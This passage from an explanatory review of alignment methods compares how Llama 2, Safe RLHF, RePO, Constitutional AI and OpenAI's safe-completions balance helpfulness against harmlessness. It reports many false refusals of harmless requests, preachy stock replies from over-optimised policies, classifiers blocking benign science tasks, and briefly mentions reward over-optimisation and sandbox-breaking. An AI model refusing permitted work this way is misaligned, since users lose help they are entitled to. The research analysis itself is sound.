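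Later researchers have used separate reward models both with and without a gate. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) describes training one reward model for each of Anthropic's two datasets, transforming the scores and then adding them. The sum acts like a logical "and", so a reply has to do well on both goals to earn a high reward. Meta's gate uses only one of the two scores for any given reply, so it never requires this. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) also uses separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and trains the safety model on adversarial prompts.

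### What happened when Meta added safety data

Meta also tested whether more safety data would make its models less helpful. It trained six models, each on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples plus 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of about 100,000 safety examples. It then scored their replies to safety prompts with the safety reward model and their replies to helpfulness prompts with the helpfulness reward model.

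As Meta added safety data, average safety scores rose substantially and the most unsafe replies gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same. Touvron and colleagues suggest that the models already had enough helpfulness data to prevent a decline.

The experiment tested only small proportions of safety data, up to about a tenth of the training mix. Unlike in Anthropic's mixtures, the safety data didn't replace any helpfulness data. Meta's result suggests that developers can add a modest amount of safety data to a large body of helpfulness data with little average loss of helpfulness. It doesn't show what would happen if adding safety data meant removing helpfulness data.

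The experiment also doesn't test the gate. The paper presents it as a change to the RLHF stage, but the procedure described is ordinary fine-tuning of the pretrained model, with two passes over the data. Meta came closer to testing the gate in a separate comparison of two intermediate versions of Llama 2-Chat, one trained with adversarial prompts in the RLHF stage and one without. The version trained with those prompts scored higher on safety and showed no clear decline in its helpfulness scores.

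Meta's own reward models did all this scoring, so any bias in them could affect every result. The helpfulness model was trained partly on safety comparisons and might have scored cautious replies too highly. Its scores generally rose with the ratings that three annotators gave the same replies on a seven-point scale, which is some evidence that it was accurate. But it could be accurate overall and still give the wrong scores on an unusual group of prompts.

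### Refusals that the average hid

In some of Meta's examples, the model became clearly less helpful as safety data was added. One user asked for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. With 1 per cent of the safety data, the model's reply scored 0.65 for helpfulness and 0.05 for safety. With all of it, the model refused and scored 0.38 and 0.93. Another prompt asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. With half the safety data, the model played along and scored 0.81 for helpfulness. With all of it, the model objected to the prompt's use of the word "abomination" for pineapple on pizza and scored 0.04.

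Meta had noticed this caution when its staff talked to the models, so it trained a classifier to count false refusals. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, the false-refusal rate rose from 0.006 per cent (one refusal) to about 0.05 per cent (eight refusals), which implies a test set of roughly 16,000 prompts. Even if each of the eight refusals scored 0.8 lower on helpfulness, the average would fall by only 0.0004, too little to notice on a graph.

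Meta also wrote 210 borderline prompts, which look dangerous but are harmless, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a kind of sweet. False refusals on these prompts rose from 15 to 27 per cent as safety data increased. The lowest rate was already high, so safety data may not be the only cause. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that in some cases their safety tuning "goes too far".

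The released model refused even more often in an independent test. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones and labelled the replies by hand. With Meta's original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat fully refused 38 per cent of the questions and partly refused another 21.6 per cent. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that mentioned violence or crime in a safe setting, such as how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*.

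Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14 per cent and partial refusals to 15.6 per cent. Much of the caution therefore came from instructions added after training. Meta dropped the system prompt in response to this and other criticism. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4 per cent of the same safe questions and answered only one of the 200 unsafe ones, so a model could be much less cautious than Llama 2-Chat without giving up much safety on this test. Röttger and colleagues designed the questions to trigger false refusals, so the rates in everyday use would be lower.

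Tests on Meta's next generation of models may help explain where the extra refusals come from. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports tests of Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that can screen users' prompts, the model's replies or both. In English, screening prompts cut safety violations by 76 per cent and screening replies cut them by 75 per cent, but false refusals rose by 95 per cent with prompt screening and 25 per cent with reply screening. Screening replies also caused far fewer extra false refusals in the other seven languages tested, with broadly similar cuts in violations.

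A reply can contain evidence that the prompt lacks. For example, a question about a "bomb drink" may look alarming, but a reply with a cocktail recipe is plainly harmless. Llama 2's gate uses evidence from both, because the risk tag is based on the prompt and the 0.15 threshold is applied to the reply. The Llama Guard results suggest that the risk tags may have caused more of Llama 2-Chat's false refusals than the threshold did, but they are only indirect evidence about training because they come from filters on a finished model.

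## How did Safe RLHF turn harmlessness into a limit?

Llama 2's gate rewards each reply for either safety or helpfulness. Safe RLHF, which a group at Peking University published in October 2023, scores every reply on both and trains the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harmfulness within a limit. During training, the penalty for harm rises while the model is over the limit and falls while it is under, so developers choose how much harm to allow instead of how heavily to penalise it.

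### Two rankings of the same replies

At Anthropic and Meta, annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks. Dai and colleagues had their annotators rank the same pair of replies twice, once for each quality. Each prompt had 3 to 6 replies, which gives 3 to 15 pairs.

Annotators based their safety labels on a checklist of 14 harms, including hate speech, financial crime and animal abuse. Two of the categories bear on persuasion and accuracy. One is misinformation, but only about ethics, laws and safety, so a wrong unemployment figure might not count. The other covers discussion of divisive topics and political ideologies, so a persuasive political message could count as unsafe even if every claim in it were true. A developer who applied the method to persuasion would therefore need a different checklist.

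Annotators at first found it hard to judge one quality while ignoring the other. The researchers wrote two guides with examples and tested about 200 candidates, of whom 70 matched the researchers' own answers at least 90 per cent of the time. When asked about each quality separately, annotators agreed with each other 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety. With a single question about overall preference, agreement fell to 61.65 per cent. If annotators had to pick one of two replies, they would agree 50 per cent of the time by chance, so separating the questions raised agreement from about 12 points above chance to between 17 and 19.

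The researchers also trained a model on the overall preferences with ordinary RLHF. It became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. The two models differed in both labels and training method, so the comparison doesn't show how much the separate labels contributed.

### A cost model with a fixed zero

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model, which scores more harmful replies higher. Rankings alone don't show where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies, so for each prompt Dai and colleagues imagined a reply exactly on that boundary and set its cost to zero.

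Each safety label then becomes one more comparison. If annotators labelled a reply $y$ unsafe, it should beat the imagined reply $y_0$ in a contest for harmfulness, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of that as

$$P(y \succ y_0) = \sigma(C(y) - C(y_0)) = \sigma(C(y)),$$

where $C$ is the cost and $\sigma$ is the same function as in Llama 2's loss. If they labelled it safe, the imagined reply should win, with probability $\sigma(-C(y))$. Writing $s = +1$ for unsafe and $s = -1$ for safe covers both cases with $\sigma(s\,C(y))$. For a pair in which annotators found $y_w$ more harmful than $y_l$, the loss is

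$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(C(y_w)-C(y_l)) - \log\sigma(s_w C(y_w)) - \log\sigma(s_l C(y_l)).$$

The first term teaches the model to rank the two replies, and the other two push each reply's cost to the correct side of zero. Nobody has to write the imagined reply, because only its cost enters the formula. A reply with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss if its label is unsafe and 2.13 if its label is safe. Adding 100 to every cost would not change the rankings, but it would put the cost of every safe reply on the wrong side of zero and greatly raise the loss.

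On test data from the first round of training, the cost model put 95.62 per cent of replies on the correct side of zero and ranked 74.47 per cent of pairs correctly. The share of replies on the correct side of zero fell to about 85 per cent in the two later rounds, perhaps because the model being trained wrote fewer blatantly harmful replies by then.

Dai and colleagues also tried using the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, without any rankings, and harmlessness improved much less. This is probably because a classifier only has to separate safe replies from unsafe ones, so its scores may be a poor guide to which of two unsafe replies is worse. The policy needs that information to improve gradually.

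### From every reply to the average

Ideally, no reply to any prompt would have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every reply that a model might write, so Dai and colleagues put the limit on the average:

$$\max_\theta\ J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $J_R$ is the average reward, and $J_C$ is the average cost plus a constant $d$ that sets how strict the limit is. In the first round $d$ was 0. In the second and third it was 3, so the average cost had to be −3 or lower.

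A standard technique, the Lagrangian method, turns this into a problem without an explicit limit:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \left[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\right].$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty on cost. If a policy breaks the limit, $J_C$ is positive and the expression in brackets grows without bound as $\lambda$ rises, so that policy can't be the minimum. If a policy respects the limit, the largest value of the expression is $-J_R$. The solution is therefore the most helpful policy that stays within the limit.

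### How the penalty moves

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier. During each policy update, the policy learns to maximise $R - \lambda C$, a weighted sum. In an invented example, a full answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of 2, while a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The full answer scores higher when the multiplier is 0.5 (3 against 1.5), but the refusal scores higher when the multiplier is 2 (3 against 0).

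After each policy update, the multiplier changes according to

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C(\theta_k),$$

where $\alpha$ controls the speed and a moving average of recent costs supplies $J_C$. If the average cost is over the limit, $J_C$ is positive and the multiplier grows. If it is under, the multiplier shrinks, but the logarithm keeps it above zero.

The first round used a starting multiplier of 1 and an $\alpha$ of 0.01. If the average cost were 6 points over the limit, one update would raise the multiplier to 1.06 and ten updates would raise it to 2.35. The increase speeds up because each update scales with the current multiplier. For the same reason, a small multiplier grows slowly, and the same ten updates would raise a multiplier of 0.1 only to about 0.106. A model that has stayed within the limit for a long time could therefore become harmful again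 before the penalty was large enough to correct it.

The method divides the policy update by $1+\lambda$ to keep training steps a similar size. When the multiplier $\lambda$ is 1, helpfulness and cost each get half the weight, and when it is 3, cost gets three-quarters.

### Results after three rounds

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000 examples to follow instructions. They chose it partly because it gave both harmful and harmless replies to the same prompts. In each of three rounds, they collected new replies and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the policy further.

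Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also attacked the current model to find prompts it still handled badly. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, the first-round model declined to answer but then described some suitable weapons. The third-round model refused and suggested mental health support.

On the evaluation prompts, the share of replies that human annotators rated harmful fell from 53.08 per cent for Alpaca-7B to 2.45 per cent after the third round. Human judges and GPT-4 also compared the models' replies in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. These are Bradley-Terry strengths on the scale used in chess, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one in favour of the higher-rated model. The last column of the table applies that rule to the reported gains.

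| Judge | Quality | Elo gain over Alpaca-7B | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Helpfulness | 363.86 | 89% |
| Humans | Harmlessness | 237.98 | 80% |
| GPT-4 | Helpfulness | 244.91 | 80% |
| GPT-4 | Harmlessness | 268.31 | 82% |

These are large gains on both goals, but Alpaca-7B was an easy model to improve. It had learned only from example answers, with no preference training, so it probably lay far inside the Pareto frontier. Gains from that starting point don't show that the two goals stop conflicting closer to the frontier.

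The evaluation prompts came from the 14 harm categories, public datasets and the researchers' own attacks. Dai and colleagues did not report a false-refusal rate, so they could have missed a problem like Llama 2-Chat's. For example, the final model refused to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, which a history student might reasonably ask about.

The experiments also covered only one starting model and exchanges of one prompt and one reply. Persuasion experiments use whole conversations, in which an early false claim can affect everything that follows. Dai and colleagues list longer conversations as future work.

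### The comparison with fixed weights

To test whether adjusting the penalty during training helped, Dai and colleagues trained other models on $R - \nu C$ with the weight $\nu$ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model's replies with Alpaca-7B's. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but smaller improvements than Safe RLHF.

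The result favours the moving penalty in practice, though the fixed weights tested were far apart, with none between 2 and 5, for example. The result does not show whether a moving penalty can in theory beat a well-chosen fixed weight.

GPT-4 may also be a poor judge of the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness criteria in Dai and colleagues' published GPT-4 instructions favour replies that follow the user's instructions, and they say that an already safe reply should offer more helpful information. The two scores therefore overlap by design. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of overlap with a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, and different instructions. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scores from Safe RLHF's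 reward and cost models. A judge that largely rates general quality could miss when a model sacrifices one goal for the other.

### How safe replies can offset unsafe ones

A limit on the average cost lets very safe replies make up for unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, a model gives two replies with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero although half its replies are unsafe. If every reply had one of these two costs, up to two-thirds could be unsafe without the average exceeding the limit. Even the stricter limit of −3 from Safe RLHF's later rounds would allow 47 per cent.

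Averaging also affects what the policy learns. In $R - \lambda C$, lowering a cost from −9 to −10 raises the score by the same amount as lowering it from 1 to 0. The policy can therefore raise its score by making harmless replies more cautious, while unsafe replies to harder prompts remain. Once the average is within the limit, the multiplier falls, and so does the penalty for those unsafe replies.

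Peng and colleagues replace each cost with $\max(C, 0)$ before averaging, so that safe replies count as zero and can't offset anything. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), trains on

$$R - \lambda \max(C, 0).$$

In RePO, a safe reply gets its full helpfulness score, and making it more cautious doesn't raise that score. Llama 2's gate has a similar effect above its threshold, but RePO's penalty starts from zero at the boundary and grows gradually, so the score doesn't jump. RePO's multiplier can only rise, up to a cap, because every unsafe reply adds to it and safe replies don't reduce it.

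Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two starting models. The cost model and GPT-4 judged replies to different sets of prompts, so the two "safe" columns in the table aren't directly comparable.

| Starting model | Further training | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | n/a |
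| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | n/a |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

Safe RLHF's result for Llama 3.2-3B clearly shows safety compensation. The average cost was almost 7 points below zero, but the cost model still scored 23 per cent of the replies as unsafe. RePO cut that share to about 9 per cent without lowering the helpfulness score.

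The same cost model guided the training and produced these figures, so over-optimisation could have inflated them. GPT-4's judgements showed the same pattern, but GPT-4 still classed 28 to 31 per cent of RePO's replies as unsafe. For Alpaca-7B, the researchers compared RePO with Dai and colleagues' released Safe RLHF model instead of training their own, so other differences in training may have contributed to the results.

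### Whether to limit the average at all

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) also uses a penalty that disappears when the model is safe enough, but it averages the costs before applying the cut-off. For the replies with costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, so there is no penalty. RePO counts the −10 as 0 before averaging and penalises the resulting 2.5. Pandit and colleagues state that their method enforces safety on average. They argue that a limit on every reply would make training brittle, because it would depend on the worst violation. That is a reasonable objection to a strict limit, but RePO's penalty averages the violations instead of depending only on the worst one.

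Their cost model reduces the problem because it gives scores between 0 and 1, so no reply can offset harmful ones with a large negative score like −10. With a hypothetical limit of 0.1 on the average score, fewer than a fifth of replies could score above 0.5.

They also fix the penalty weight in advance. Their theorem guarantees that if rewards never exceed $R_{\max}$ in size and the weight is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the best policy for their objective exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. With rewards of up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, the weight would have to be at least 100. In practice they used a moderate weight chosen by experiment, so the theorem may not cover the models they trained.

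Much of their criticism concerns Safe RLHF's cost model. They argue that its rankings can push a safe reply's cost above zero just because the other replies are even safer. Five replies produce ten rankings but only five safety labels, so the rankings could outweigh the labels. However, the published loss includes both replies' labels for every pair, which makes 20 label terms for ten rankings. If a safe reply has a cost of zero and the other replies are safer, each of its label terms pushes its cost down with a strength of one half, and each ranking term pushes it up less strongly. As written, the loss should therefore keep the costs of safe replies below zero, as long as the model can fit the scores freely.

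The evidence from their tests is stronger. They collected a Safe RLHF model's replies to 1,000 prompts and scored them with both Safe RLHF's cost model and their own. Safe RLHF's cost model passed only 94. Theirs, which was trained on 2,500 labelled examples without any rankings, passed 786, and human experts agreed that 714 of those were safe. Safe RLHF's cost model had therefore rejected at least 628 replies that the experts considered safe. One reply that it marked as unsafe told a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith.

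That failure rate is hard to reconcile with the roughly 86 per cent accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured on their own data, so the choice of prompts probably matters a lot. But a cost model that reacts to alarming words would cause the same false refusals as Anthropic's red-teaming data, however a developer enforced the limit.

Human judges compared the two methods' replies to 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, the newer method won 54.4 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness and 59.5 per cent on harmlessness. The newer method changed both the cost model and the penalty, so its modest advantage can't be credited to either one alone.

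### How sure the developer can be

Even a limit on the average is hard to check, because developers only ever see a sample of replies. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this in two steps. During training, they add a safety margin to the average cost, which is larger when costs vary more. After training, they test the model on prompts they had set aside and calculate an upper bound on its true average cost:

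$$U = \bar{C} + t\,\frac{S}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost of $m$ test replies, $S$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ depends on how confident the developer wants to be. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

Suppose the limit is zero, the test replies have an average cost of −1 and a standard deviation of 5, and the developer wants 90 per cent confidence. With 100 replies, the upper bound is about −0.35 and the model passes. With 25 replies and the same average, the bound is about 0.32 and the model fails.

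The method is meant to guarantee that the chance of returning a model over the limit is no higher than a figure the developer chooses. In an experiment with that figure set at 10 per cent, none of 30 trained models was over the limit. This result is consistent with the guarantee but barely enough to support it, since a method with a true failure rate of 9 per cent would still produce 30 successes in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

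The researchers also tried stricter limits, training one model with each method at each limit. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the new method met all five. When GPT-4 compared replies to 100 prompts, the new method won 55 and lost 30 on helpfulness, and won 46 and lost 29 on harmlessness.

The guarantee is narrower than "safe" suggests. It still covers only the average cost, and it assumes that users will send prompts like those in the test. It also relies on the cost model, which Chittepu and colleagues trained on rankings alone, without the label terms that make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe replies in Safe RLHF. Their training doesn't tie zero to that boundary, so a model could pass the test while its typical reply was harmful, or fail while its typical reply was harmless.

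### Setting the multiplier without retraining

All these methods change the model's parameters, which takes a lot of computation to repeat whenever the limit changes. The 2026 paper that measured GPT-4o-mini's overlapping ratings proposes a method that needs less computation, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA). LARA generates several candidate replies to each prompt and returns the one with the highest value of $R - \lambda C$, without changing the model.

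The developer finds the multiplier beforehand on a small set of prompts. According to the method's theory, raising the multiplier never increases the average cost, so a simple search can find the smallest value that meets the limit. In tests with Llama 3.2-3B, this value was 0.6. Smaller multipliers failed to meet the limit, and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary.

LARA gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that left the model's parameters unchanged, but Safe RLHF did better in both the model-based and the GPT-4o-mini evaluations. Training can teach a model to write better replies, while selection is limited to replies the original model already writes. LARA also keeps the average limit, so it does not prevent safety compensation.

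It is still the easiest of these methods to apply to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues already selected replies by their predicted effect on belief. Subtracting a multiple of each candidate reply's inaccuracy from that prediction would require no further training of the chat model, but it would require an accuracy score quick enough to calculate for every candidate during a conversation.

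## How much of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was unavoidable?

RePO produced models that were safer and more helpful than Safe RLHF's, so at least part of the conflict in the earlier models came from how researchers trained them. Three sources of conflict are worth separating because each needs a different remedy.

Some of the conflict comes from the request itself. When someone asks how to become a serial killer, helping is itself harmful, so no training method can make a model both fully helpful and fully harmless. Another source is data collection, as when Anthropic's red-teaming data taught its reward model to accept evasive refusals. Conflict can also arise when a model is too weak to tell risky requests from harmless ones that resemble them, because it then has to refuse some harmless requests or answer some risky ones.

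Many of the earlier findings reflect more than one of these sources. Anthropic's reward models trained on one goal scored below chance on the other, probably because of dangerous requests, and the problem was made worse by data in which the less harmful reply was often just evasive. Larger reward models lost less accuracy when trained on both goals, which suggests that weak models were one cause. Llama 2's average helpfulness stayed flat as Meta added safety data, as one would expect if most ordinary requests involve no conflict. Its refusals of borderline prompts came from mistaking harmless requests for risky ones. In Safe RLHF, annotators agreed more often when they judged each quality separately, so asking for a single overall judgement adds confusion during labelling. Safe RLHF's penalty, which changed during training, also worked better than fixed weights, but that result concerns the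 training procedure and doesn't fit any of the three sources.

If data collection caused much of the conflict, better labels should make a model safer without making it much less helpful. Anthropic tried this in December 2022.

### Constitutional AI and better labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced all human harmlessness labels with a language model's judgements, guided by a "constitution" of sixteen short written principles.

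The researchers started with a model trained only on helpfulness and gave it red-teaming prompts. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. They then instructed the model to criticise its reply and then rewrite it without the harm. The new reply advised against hacking the wifi, explaining that it would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers collected four such revisions for each of 182,831 prompts and fine-tuned a pretrained model on them, together with ordinary helpful replies. These revisions supplied the reasoned refusals that Anthropic's first dataset lacked.

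The fine-tuned model then wrote two replies to each red-teaming prompt. A separate model answered a multiple-choice question about which reply better followed one of the principles, and the probabilities it gave the two options became the label. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons, then used it for reinforcement learning as before.

The resulting policy was "virtually never evasive", even though harmlessness comparisons outnumbered helpfulness ones by about 1.35 to 1, the reverse of the balance in Anthropic's earlier data. Red-teaming prompts also slightly outnumbered helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. The amount of harmlessness data therefore can't have been the main cause of the evasive replies, and the content of the labels mattered more.

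Crowdworkers compared the new models with Anthropic's older ones 10,274 times for helpfulness and 8,135 times for harmlessness. They judged the new models significantly more harmless than both the helpfulness-only models and those trained on human labels for both goals. At a given level of helpfulness, the new models were less harmful, so better labels had reduced the conflict between the two goals. Some trade-off remained. When the labelling model reasoned step by step before choosing, the resulting policy was slightly more harmless and seemed slightly less helpful.

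The comparison put the older models at a disadvantage. Anthropic had originally told workers to choose the more harmless reply, so "I can't answer that" often won. For the new tests, it told them to prefer a reply that explained its objection when both were equally harmless. The older combined model had learned from the earlier labels to give evasive replies, which the new rule marked down. Its harmlessness rating fell late in training, and the researchers suspected this was because it was becoming more evasive. Part of the measured gain therefore comes from a better definition of a harmless reply, which is still progress because the old definition had caused much of the conflict.

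Better labels did not remove the conflict that arises when the request itself is harmful. The researchers scored successive revisions with reward models trained on human judgements. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, but scores from the helpfulness-only reward model fell. If a user asks how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, politely explaining why hacking is wrong is better than refusing without explanation, but it still doesn't help the user do what they asked.

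Over-optimisation also returned in a new form. Policies trained for too long became preachy and added stock comfort, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to red-teaming prompts. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did limiting how confident the labels could be. When the labelling model reasoned step by step, it usually gave one option a probability near 100 per cent, so the researchers restricted its labels to between 40 and 60 per cent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, lowering a label from 99 to 60 per cent reduces the target gap between the two replies' scores from 4.6 points to 0.4, which gives the policy less to gain from extreme replies.

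Constitutional AI also depends on a model that can recognise harm. On 438 test comparisons, larger language models were better at picking the more helpful, honest and harmless reply, and step-by-step reasoning improved their choices further. Because the labels came from a model, Constitutional AI is evidence about weak models as well as about labels.

### Safe-completions and judging the reply

However well a model refuses, it still has to judge when to refuse. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, learned to base this decision mainly on the request, and small changes in wording could reverse it. When asked for the electrical specifications to ignite a pyrogen (a material often used in fireworks) from a distance, o3 gave a full set of calculations. It refused a request for the same information when slightly different wording made the purpose sound more suspicious.

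Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe OpenAI's alternative, which the company used for GPT-5. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives reasons and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each reply to a safety-related prompt with

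$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of OpenAI's content policy gets a safety score of 0, a borderline one gets something in between, and a fully compliant reply gets 1. The helpfulness score covers both doing what the user asked and helping indirectly, for instance by suggesting a safe alternative.

Suppose that full instructions score 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general guidance scores 0.6 and 1 (the numbers are invented). Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0.095, 0.1 and 0.6, so the reward for general guidance is by far the highest. The bare refusal earns only 0.1, whereas under Llama 2's gate it could earn close to the maximum on a tagged prompt. The product also has no sudden jump at a threshold. Because the safety score is capped at 1, a reply that already scores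 1 gains nothing from extra caution.

Multiplying the two scores can still favor a less safe reply. A reply with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0.7 earns 0.7, more than the fully safe guidance earns in the example. The method therefore relies on the safety model giving very low scores to anything OpenAI wants to rule out.

OpenAI trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusals and one with safe-completions, to isolate the effect of the new training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The table's helpfulness columns leave out ties.

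| Models compared | Safe, refusal training | Safe, safe-completions | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe-completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

A reasoning model also graded replies to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts, where the same information could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and by 10 points on malicious prompts. In the matched pair, safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on malicious ones, with a small decline on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. The remaining unsafe replies also tended to be less harmful. Among unsafe replies to prompts about biological risks, 42.7 per cent of o3's posed moderate or high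 harm, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's.

Yuan and colleagues have shown that refusals can be much more useful, but not that helping no longer conflicts with safety. Their automatic grader scored helpfulness from 1 to 4, with 1 for a bare refusal and 2 for safety education. On malicious prompts, the matched safe-completion model scored more than a point higher than the refusal-trained one. A model can gain a point by replacing "I can't help with that" with a warning about the risks, even though the person still doesn't get what they asked for.

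The grader also scored helpfulness only for safe replies. If a fireworks technician no longer gets the calculations that o3 would have given, the score doesn't reflect the loss, because it excludes o3's unsafe answer. The human reviewers compared every pair of replies, including unsafe ones, and still found the safe-completion models more helpful overall, though the technician may be worse off.

OpenAI also changed its policy of refusing anything that closely resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. The new policy allows general information and forbids only replies that would make a harmful act materially easier. A user can now ask which methods car thieves commonly use and get a broad overview. Some of the old conflict existed only because the company based its rule on the request instead of on what a reply would enable someone to do.

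Other researchers have also moved away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reviews a growing body of work on explanations and safer alternatives, and proposes a method that makes refusals more constructive without changing the decision to refuse.

### False refusals in 2025 and 2026

On simple tests, recent models rarely give harmful replies or refuse harmless requests. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave a harmless reply to 98.76 per cent of single-message harmful requests, compared with 97.27 per cent for Claude Opus 4. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the February 2026 model of that name refused 0.04 per cent of harmless requests that came with rich context.

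These refusal rates depend heavily on the prompts. In 2023, Llama 2-Chat refused ordinary prompts nearly as rarely, but it often refused borderline ones.

More recent system cards, which developers publish with new models, also describe low false-refusal rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the model kept a high rate of harmless replies and had one of the lowest false-refusal rates of any recent model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, describes false refusals as rare but reports a slightly lower rate of harmless replies than for Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

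The trade-off is easier to see on cybersecurity tasks. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Opus 5.5 moved in the opposite direction. Without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, it had the highest rate of helping with benign and dual-use security tasks among the models tested, and the lowest rate of refusing malicious ones. Both models were upgrades overall, but neither improved at both helping with legitimate requests and refusing malicious ones.

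Anthropic handles the riskiest of these requests with classifiers that are separate from the model. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards. In Anthropic's standard safety tests, the model itself very rarely refused harmless requests. The classifiers were much more cautious. When they block a request, a less capable model answers it instead. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they acted in under 5 per cent of sessions on average.

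The share was far higher for some users. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, outside testers found that Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, and flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that the model refused nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Anthropic has since narrowed the classifiers. In September, it reported fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but chose a wide safety margin that it knew would block some benign uses. In early testing of Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports reductions of about 60 per cent for cybersecurity and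 40 per cent for biology, and cites Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are as robust as before. If the claim is right and users sent similar requests, more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks prevented no harm.

### Does safety still cost capability?

Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, which makes it unusually easy to measure one loss in performance that safeguards cause. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points to a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and cites an Anthropic footnote that attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards interfering with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Better classifiers could reduce this loss, since it comes from imperfect screening.

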